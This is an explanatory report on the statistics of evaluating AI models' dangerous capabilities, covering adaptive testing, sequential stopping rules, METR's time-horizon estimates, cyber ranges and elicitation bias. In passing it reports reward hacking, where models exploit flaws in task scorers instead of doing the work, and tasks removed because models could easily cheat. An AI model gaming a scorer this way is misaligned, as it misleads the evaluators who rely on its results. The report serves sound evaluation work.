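About six more items would bring the standard error down to 0.3, a common stopping point. But two models tested to that precision would need to differ by about 1.2 logits for the test to detect the difference with 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.3 logits with the same power requires a standard error of 0.076 for each model, which takes about 175 items of this quality.

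Adaptive selection finds items that match the models' ability when nobody knows that ability in advance. Compared with using equally discriminating items spread evenly within 3 logits of the models, it cuts the number of items required from about 530 to 175. It can't reduce the number further, because 175 already assumes a perfect match. The saving is much smaller when the evaluator already knows roughly how able the models are, as is usual when comparing a new model with its predecessor.

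### Testing against a cut score

The loop is a poor fit for a threshold decision. It picks items to match the model's estimated ability rather than the cut score, and it continues until the estimate is precise, even if the verdict was clear long before. The evaluator should instead choose items that are informative at the cut score and stop once the evidence is strong enough to place the model on one side of it.

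Psychometricians call this computerized classification testing, or mastery testing when the only outcomes are pass and fail. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes two components of a mastery test, a stopping rule and a method of selecting items. One widely studied stopping rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced during the Second World War for quality control.

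#### Wald's test

Suppose a success rate of 5% is dangerous and a rate of 1% is safe. After each trial, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 5% divided by their probability if it is 1%. The evaluator stops and concludes that the rate is 5% if Λ rises to an upper bound A, or that it is 1% if Λ falls to a lower bound B. Otherwise, the evaluator runs another trial.

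The bounds follow from the error rates. Let α be the chance of a false alarm (concluding 5% when the truth is 1%) and β the chance of a miss (concluding 1% when the truth is 5%). Every sequence of results that ends at the upper bound is at least A times as probable at 5% as at 1%. Adding up all these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Aα. In the same way, the sequences that end at the lower bound give β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities:

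A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, A is 4.75 and B is 0.0625. A success multiplies Λ by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

| Results so far | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Success on trial 1 | 5.00 | 5% |
| First success on trial 2 | 4.80 | 5% |
| First success on trial 3 | 4.60 | Continue |
| 67 failures, no success | 0.063 | Continue |
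| 68 failures, no success | 0.061 | 1% |
| 107 failures, one success on trial 3 or later | 0.061 | 1% |

Each success after the second trial adds 39 to the number of failures needed to clear the model, unless a further success comes soon enough to settle for 5%. The test takes about 91 trials on average for a model with a true rate of 1%, and about 47 for one at 5%. It clears the 1% model 89% of the time. The fixed design with 124 trials and at most two successes clears that model 87% of the time, so the sequential test does slightly better with about a quarter fewer trials. (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's saving of up to 40% came from a test of this kind.)

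Wald's bounds are approximate because Λ usually passes a bound without landing exactly on it. In this example, the actual false-alarm rate is about 11%, well below 20%, but the miss rate is 5.4%. Setting B to 0.05, which takes 73 straight failures instead of 68, guarantees a miss rate of at most 5%.

A developer could fairly object to a test that can end after one lucky success on the first trial. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 5% as well fixes this, because the test then needs at least two successes to conclude that the success rate is 5%. Clearing a model that never succeeds takes only four more trials, 72 instead of 68.

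The success rate observed in a test that stopped early is also a bad estimate of the true rate. If a test stops after a success on the first trial, the observed rate is 100%. Shim (2025) notes in *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* that early stopping tends to exaggerate effects. Developers should therefore report the verdict and the stopping rule, and use a separate sample if they want to estimate the rate.

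Shim's own method is for comparisons where the size of the gap is unknown. It averages the likelihood over many possible gaps, treats gaps smaller than a chosen margin as negligible, and lets the evaluator check the results after every observation. But it stops early only when it finds a difference, so it is better at detecting a difference than at showing that any difference is negligible.

#### Using items of known difficulty

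The 5% and 1% in this example are success rates on randomly drawn items. If the evaluator chooses items by difficulty, the raw success rate depends on which items were chosen, so the likelihood ratio has to come from the item curves. The evaluator picks one ability level slightly below the cut score and one slightly above it, then calculates the probability of each response at both levels.

With a discrimination of 1, items exactly at the cut score, and abilities half a logit to either side, each pass adds 0.5 to the logarithm of Λ and each failure subtracts 0.5. With the same bounds, the test stops with the verdict "above" once passes outnumber failures by four, and "below" once failures outnumber passes by six. It needs an average of 19 items for a model half a logit below the cut score and 15 for one half a logit above, while a fixed test with similar error rates would need about 32. A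 model exactly at the cut score needs 24 items on average, and one that is 2 logits below needs eight. An adaptive test that stops at a standard error of 0.3 would use about 40 such items for each of these models.

The test has no maximum length, so evaluators generally use a truncated version that forces a verdict after N items. For dangerous capabilities, the natural verdict at that point is "not cleared".

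*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) calculates how a test should best allocate its questions among items to place students in achievement levels, using 268 items from a US science assessment. At 28 of the ability levels studied, the best allocation repeats a single item, and one level needs a mix. Students would remember a repeated question. Evaluators could run one item on an AI model a hundred times, but they shouldn't, because the classification would then depend entirely on whether the model happens to be good at that item.

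Developers often need separate verdicts on several capabilities, such as biology and chemistry. If the abilities are correlated, results on one can shorten the test of the other. But *A pre-rule for the sequential probability ratio test* (Hu, Shih and Chen, 2025) reports that using the correlation led to fewer correct classifications than ignoring it when the cut score was at the test-takers' average. Using the correlation could also hide an unusual skill in one area, as pooling can, so it seems wiser to keep the verdicts separate.

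### Adaptive tests of language models

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested the adaptive loop on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Neighbouring checkpoints differ little, so this study is closer than most to the problem of detecting small differences. The team calibrated six public benchmarks on 102 models, then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. The table shows how much measured performance fluctuated between checkpoints relative to its overall change during training, where lower values are better.

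| Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the reduction came from choosing items adaptively. With 100 items, the correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its measured performance rose from 0.64 with random items and plain accuracy to 0.85 with the adaptive test. This is good evidence that adaptive selection helps with small differences when the calibration suits the models. Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items, because they tend to have low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 in adaptive sets.

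Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping the test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For one model, reaching that threshold took around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Any fixed length would therefore have used more items than necessary early in training or given too imprecise an estimate midway through.

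The method is less useful for testing a model stronger than the ones used for calibration. Such a model quickly reaches items that none of the calibration models solved, and the software then has no basis for choosing among them. These may well be the items that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system calibrated on more than 3,000 models. ATLAS stops a test when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but it always uses at least 30 items and at most 500. At the strictest threshold, it used an average of 41 items from HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 items about everyday situations. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole benchmark by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items.

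The saving is impressive, but the average error is about twice the 0.08 that a standard error of 0.1 implies. It was similarly large on WinoGrande (0.155), though not on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness (0.064). To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, the items must provide an average information of 2.4 each, which requires a discrimination above 3. Estimates that high are probably inflated, because the software selects items with the highest estimates. If the true standard error is 0.2, two models must be 0.8 units apart, instead of 0.4, for the test to reliably detect the difference, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

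The estimates were less accurate for models newer than those used for calibration. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. At the strictest setting, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the shortage of calibration models by using a non-public bank of 2,815 medical questions calibrated on more than 40,000 students. For 38 models, a test that stopped at a standard error of 0.3 used 1.3% of the questions, or about 37, and its estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. But the questions hardly differ in difficulty (a standard deviation of 0.20) or discrimination (0.08), so choosing among them adaptively can help only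 a little. Most of the reduction in questions probably comes from accepting lower precision. For a model whose ability matches the questions, the whole bank would give a standard error of about 0.04.

### Ranking a varied group is not separating two similar models

Spagliardi and colleagues come closest to a test of dangerous capability, because one of their six benchmarks is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology related to bioweapons. They ran 29 models on it. They then repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the other 19, and compared how the ten ranked on a short test with how they ranked on the full benchmark.

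| Items used | Adaptive test | Random items, plain score | Random items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (6%) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 234 (18%) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The adaptive test has a slightly higher rank correlation than a random set at 78 items, but the advantage almost disappears at 234.

A rank correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence that a short test orders similar models correctly. If a test swapped the first and second of ten models, the third and fourth, and so on down the list, its correlation would still be 0.94, higher than this test's. Most of the correlation comes from separating strong models from weak ones, which few safety decisions depend on.

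Even if 78 adaptively chosen items are as informative as 234 random ones, the smallest difference they can reliably detect near a success rate of 50% is about 9 points, assuming that pairing reduces the noise as much as Wang found on other benchmarks. Running all 1,273 items once each would detect a difference of about 4 points. A developer who needs to detect a 3-point difference should add items or runs rather than leave items out.

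Results varied across the other benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, six adaptive items reached a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items reached 0.90, while the adaptive test reached only 0.82 with 3,000 items. An evaluator should therefore compare any adaptive test with the same number of random items before relying on it.

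Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern on their eight benchmarks. With about ten adaptive items, they estimated full scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random items. At 25 items, the advantage was 4% to 21%. By 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

They also report that a 40-item test can distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models. This is weak evidence that the test can separate similar models, because the models range from about one billion to about a trillion parameters and most pairs are very different. A pair also counts as distinguished if the test separates it on any one of the eight benchmarks. If each benchmark had a 5% false-alarm rate and the results were independent, the test would separate two identical models 34% of the time. Of the 41 pairs it could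 not separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company, which are the comparisons developers most often have to make.

The two studies show that adaptive testing can shorten safety benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers truthfully. A model can refuse every harmful request and still have dangerous knowledge. Only the WMDP-Bio result is directly about dangerous capability, and it covers only knowledge.

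*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied systems that really are similar. It used 574 test runs of one data-analysis agent at Meta on a 519-question benchmark, collected over 52 days as developers changed the agent. It calibrated on the first half of the runs and tested on the second.

With 50 questions, an adaptive test that assumed a single ability estimated the full-benchmark score with an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 4.4 for randomly selected questions. The adaptive test was more accurate than random selection only from about 100 questions. A version that allowed for several abilities was more accurate than random selection at every length, with an average error of 1.03 points at 200 questions. If errors of that size are independent for two versions of the agent, the 200-question test can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more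 on the full benchmark. She and Lin did not test how often a short test would change a release decision.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, similarly concludes that even with early stopping, comparing models that perform similarly may require almost the full benchmark.

### Costs and complications

Items often differ in cost, so the software should pick the item that provides the most information per dollar. An item that provides 0.15 units of information for $5 is better value than one that provides 0.25 for $20. The evaluator still has to reserve part of the test for expensive items if they measure something the cheap ones don't.

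Adaptive testing is hardly worth the trouble for multiple-choice questions, because they are already cheap to run. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 in total running 29 models on WMDP-Bio and SafetyBench, or less than $4 per model for more than 12,000 questions. Adaptive testing is worthwhile when each item needs hours of computing or an expert grader, but few models have attempted such items, so the items' difficulty is uncertain.

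An adaptive test also has to wait for each result before choosing the next item. Two hundred tasks of ten minutes each would take 33 hours this way. Multistage testing, which *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes as increasingly common in educational testing, chooses a group of items at a time. With five groups of 40 tasks, and the tasks within each group run in parallel, the same test would take 50 minutes.

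#### Different items for different models

Giving two models different items loses some of the benefit of a paired analysis. An item may be easier for models from the same developer than its calibrated difficulty suggests. This error cancels if both models take the item, but not if only one does. If such errors have a standard deviation of one logit, using different items multiplies the variance of the estimated gap by about 1.25 with one run per item and by 3.5 with ten, because repeated runs reduce only the run noise. The software can avoid this by choosing items that are informative midway between the two models' ability estimates and giving the same items to both.

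#### Exposure and balance

Without a limit on reuse, the selection rule picks the most informative items again and again, which increases the risk that they leak into training data. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, reviews methods that prevent this overuse. In the randomesque method, the software picks at random from the few most informative items. ATLAS picks from the top five, and no item appeared in more than 12% of its tests. Calibration also exposes items, because an evaluator who calibrates a secret item on fifty commercial models has to send it to every company that hosts one of them.

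Han also covers content balancing, which reserves a share of the test for each topic. Dangerous-capability tests need this because a rule that maximises information could fill a biology test with theory questions and include none on laboratory work.

### Fixed short forms

The alternative is to choose a short set of items once and give it to every model. Spagliardi and colleagues built such sets by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the standard errors of the calibration models. On WMDP-Bio, 78 items chosen this way reached a rank correlation of 0.85, about the same as random items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' fixed 25-item test of truthfulness did better than random items, reaching 0.83 compared with 0.67.

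She and Lin's team chose fixed forms for everyday use even though the best adaptive test was more accurate. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.40 points, and it was 1.47 on five other families of agents without new calibration. The questions in a fixed form can run in parallel, and developers can see which ones a change has broken.

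A fixed set of items is usually better for comparing two similar frontier models. The evaluator can use a few adaptive items to find the new model's approximate level, then give both models the same large set of items at that level and run each item several times.

A fixed-form test can still stop early once the remaining items can't change the verdict, a rule called curtailment. For example, the design that clears a model after 59 trials without a success can stop at the first success. A model with a true rate of 5% then takes 19 trials on average instead of 59, and the error rates don't change. *Shortening the Current Opioid Misuse Measure via computer-based testing* found that curtailment shortened a medical questionnaire by 22% on average without making its classifications less accurate. A looser rule, which stops once the remaining questions are very unlikely to matter, shortened it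 by 37%, also with no loss of accuracy.

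## When the tasks are long and few

Adaptive selection and short forms help when evaluators have more items than they can run, but evaluations of autonomous work and cyberattack usually have too few. Their tasks take skilled people hours or days, and one evaluation may contain only a few dozen.

Every task needs a working environment, an automatic scorer and instructions that a stranger can follow. Evaluators may also have to pay people to attempt it. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, on top of the cost of writing the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testing each model with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in total. This takes at least one to two weeks,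 because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the work.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Few models can pass the longest tasks, so evaluators can't estimate those tasks' difficulty well from models' results. METR instead measures difficulty by how long people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert four hours, however long the model takes.

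To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If every model has the same slope, this is the Rasch curve with an ability of β log₂ h and a difficulty of β log₂ t.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 logits per doubling of task length on METR's original tasks. At that slope, each doubling cuts the odds of success by almost half, and a model with twice the horizon of another is 0.6 logits more able. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would pass about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 48 minutes.

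We can use this slope to calculate how far apart two models' horizons must be for a small set of tasks to detect the difference. The table assumes a paired analysis, tasks that match the models' ability, and that one model's lead over the other varies from task to task with a standard deviation of one logit.

| Tasks near the models' level | Detectable ratio of horizons, one run per task | Detectable ratio, six runs per task |
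|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 31 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 700 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With 14 long tasks and six runs of each, an evaluator would often fail to notice that one model's horizon is three times as long as another's.

### How METR calculates its intervals

METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR computes the intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. METR repeats this many times and fits the curve to each new sample. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

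The procedure treats the tasks as a sample from a wider population, which is right for a claim about software work in general. Repeated runs narrow these intervals only slightly. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, even unlimited runs would cut the variance of its average score by only a third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if human time explained all the differences in difficulty and the runs were independent.

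METR also draws the samples for each model separately, so the intervals don't account for two models having attempted the same tasks. They can therefore overlap even when a paired analysis would find a clear difference. For example, when METR replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 in Inspect (39 to 150). These intervals mostly overlap, yet a paired test on the task scores found that o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Evaluators comparing two models should therefore ask for the results on each task rather than rely on the published intervals.

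### Adding long tasks

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, models could easily cheat, or the scorer had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Old estimate in minutes (interval) | New estimate in minutes (interval) |
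|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |

The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the interval became 40% narrower, slightly more than the square-root rule predicts for 2.2 times as many long tasks. Even so, if two models had intervals this wide and independent errors, their horizons would have to differ more than fourfold for an evaluator to detect the difference with 80% power, down from about twelvefold before the update.

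The new tasks also changed the scale. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one, although neither model had changed. METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it added them without rigid selection criteria. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare a horizon from one version of the suite with a threshold set on another unless they link the two versions. METR could do this for the 14 models it reran, but some older models were no longer available.

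### Where the suite ends

The estimates became unstable again within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the suite was nearly saturated and capability levels in this range were very hard to tell apart. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

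The slope of the curve helps explain this limit. At 0.6 logits per doubling, a task provides at least about half of the maximum information if its length is between one eighth and eight times the model's horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, that range is two to 128 hours, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Almost all the evidence therefore came from tasks shorter than the horizon. Such tasks can show that the horizon isn't much shorter than estimated, but they can't rule out a much longer one. This is why the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower bound was less than half the estimate.

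*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, had already objected that the decisive part of the scale rested on just 14 samples. It also questioned the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it passed none that take two to four hours. With 14 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is 13 points, so a gap like this could be chance or could reflect which topics happened to appear at that length. A developer could also raise its model's horizon considerably by training on similar topics, even without seeing the tasks.

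### Modelling choices

Near the end of the suite, the shape of the curve matters more because there are fewer results to determine it. In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depend on the analysis. It had just removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes, and this correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table shows how other changes to the analysis would affect the estimates for recent models.

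| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out public tasks | Similar for most models, 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most models |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 30% lower for frontier models, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |

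Results on short tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizons. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a minute or two, but models occasionally do. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. An evaluator who compares two models by their 50% horizons could therefore rank one higher because it failed more easy tasks.

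Using the same slope for every model reduces this problem. The shared-slope curve also predicted held-out results better than any other curve METR tried, probably because fitting a separate slope for each model adds more noise than useful detail.

A handful of tasks can change a result considerably. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to seven. METR traced almost all of the difference to five research-engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation problems, so its horizon depends on how many of them the suite contains.

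Most of these changes leave the estimate inside METR's published interval, and METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. But a 35% reduction in the estimate can move a model below a safety threshold, so the developer should settle on the curve when it sets the threshold.

#### Two meanings of 80%

An 80% horizon is ambiguous because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) distinguishes the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty from the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task. The hardest tasks lower the random-task figure. For what appears to be Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gives about 110 minutes for an average task and five minutes for a random one.

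METR's figure was 42 minutes. In a reply to the post, METR says its method is closer to the random-task definition and that it doesn't know why Moss's figure for that definition is so low. Until the discrepancy is resolved, a threshold such as "an 80% horizon of one hour" needs both a definition of the horizon and a fitting method. Opus 4.5 would be above this threshold by one of these calculations and below it by the other two.

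#### Equal ratios can be unequal improvements

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of 228 tasks from models' results, without requiring difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for models. Outside that range, the relationship is almost linear. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

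Their curves predicted held-out results better overall, mainly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, but made little difference for the strongest models. Nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond a day. If tasks that take people two days are barely harder for models than one-day tasks, a small gain in ability could make the horizon jump. One safeguard is to report the estimated ability alongside the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, the abilities from their model were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so the published chart may be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of human time.

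### How long the tasks really take

Nguyen and Fithian also note that 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on experts' estimates for them. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In its March analysis, METR calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

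If these errors are independent, they partly average out over many tasks. But METR probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated this bias by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. It estimated that errors in task length account for 25–40% of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under the standard curve, but warns that the extrapolation is very uncertain.

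*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of people who finish a task and ignores those who fail, although people who give up would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Uncertainty about human times also widens the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

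These errors matter most for thresholds expressed in hours. If METR has overestimated the length of every task twofold, every model's horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The trend is also robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and distort the trend. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

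### The November 2026 update

METR's next update extended the scale by adding tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

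If horizons keep doubling about every four months, close to METR's earlier estimate of 131 days, the horizons of models released three months apart will typically differ by a factor of 1.7. Under the assumptions of the first table, an evaluator would need about 90 well-matched tasks, run six times each, to detect that difference. For models released a month apart, the factor would be only 1.2, and detecting it would take about 810 tasks. If each task took 32 hours, timing two people on all 810 would cost more than $16 million at the rate above. Evaluators are therefore unlikely to separate consecutive releases by time horizon alone, even when progress is fast.

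Timing people also stops working as a measure of difficulty when a task is too hard for the available experts to finish. METR already relies on estimates for some tasks because nobody who attempted them succeeded.

The open-ended tasks require judgement and have no automatic scorer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. On a finer scale, however, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A yes-or-no score for usefulness would have shown no progress. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

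METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Each result needs expert graders, the experts may disagree, and an evaluator can't calculate a doubling time from a few verbal grades. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's tasks, which are easier and more checkable, though people disagree about what the gap means. For a threshold such as fully automated AI research, the tasks that METR can measure precisely may leave out the abilities that matter most.

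### One network attempted many times

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, have even fewer items. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range, both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, including 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If Sol also made 12 attempts, the chance of two equally capable models splitting as completely as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did is less than one in a million.

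The size of the gap is much less certain. With 95% confidence for each bound, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78% and Sol's is at most 22%. That puts the models at least 2.5 logits apart, but the results give no upper limit on the gap. Sol might have needed only one more technique to get in, or it might have been far from succeeding.

The runs also all use the same network, so statistically they are repeated attempts at one item. Suppose the true gap between the two models on this network is 2.5 logits. GPT-6.2 Astra would be expected to lead on about 96% of other networks if the gap varies between networks with a standard deviation of one logit, but on only about 72% if the standard deviation is three logits. The institute can't find out which figure is closer to the truth by repeating runs on one network.

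Adding networks would help far more than adding runs. Suppose an evaluator can do 30 runs per model on networks that match the models' ability, and the gap between the models varies across networks with a standard deviation of one logit. Using all 30 runs on one network gives a standard error of 1.1 logits for the average gap, compared with 0.6 for three runs on each of ten networks. Ranking the two Astra models would also require harder networks, because both have reached the ceiling on this one. Partial credit for each stage of the attack would help with models like Sol that never finish, but it can't separate two models that complete every stage.

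## Errors that more items do not remove

Testing on more networks would reduce random error, which changes from one sample of items or runs to the next, but not bias, which shifts every sample in the same direction. For example, if one model has better tools than the other, testing on ten networks instead of one would not remove that advantage.

Suppose an evaluator sizes a test to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power, which requires a standard error of 1.07 points. The two models are equally capable, but better elicitation adds 2 points to one model's score. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 46%. Doubling the number of items raises it to about 75%, because a more precise test is more likely to detect the 2-point elicitation effect.

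| Points added to one model by better elicitation | False alarms, planned number of items | Twice as many items | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 1 | 15% | 26% | 46% | 84% |
| 2 | 46% | 75% | 96% | Over 99% |

Bias can also hide a real difference. If the new model is truly 3 points ahead but worse elicitation lowers its score by 2 points, the test's power is 15% instead of 80%, and doubling the items raises it only to 26%.

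An evaluator can allow for bias by declaring a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors plus the largest plausible bias. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes nine times as many items with an allowance of 2 points as with no allowance, and 2.25 times as many with an allowance of 1 point, even if there turns out to be no bias. Halving the possible bias therefore helps as much here as quadrupling the number of items, and it is often cheaper.

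### Unequal elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart describe an extreme case from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. Other researchers then changed the software that connected the model to its tools, without changing the model itself, and it exploited 71%, a gain of 3.8 logits.

A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that one recent model's 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. On one of AISI's simulated networks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with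 a budget below 30 million tokens.

Even a modest difference in the budgets given to two models can distort a comparison between them. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. If a tenfold increase adds 10 points, giving one model twice the other's budget creates a false gap of about 3 points.

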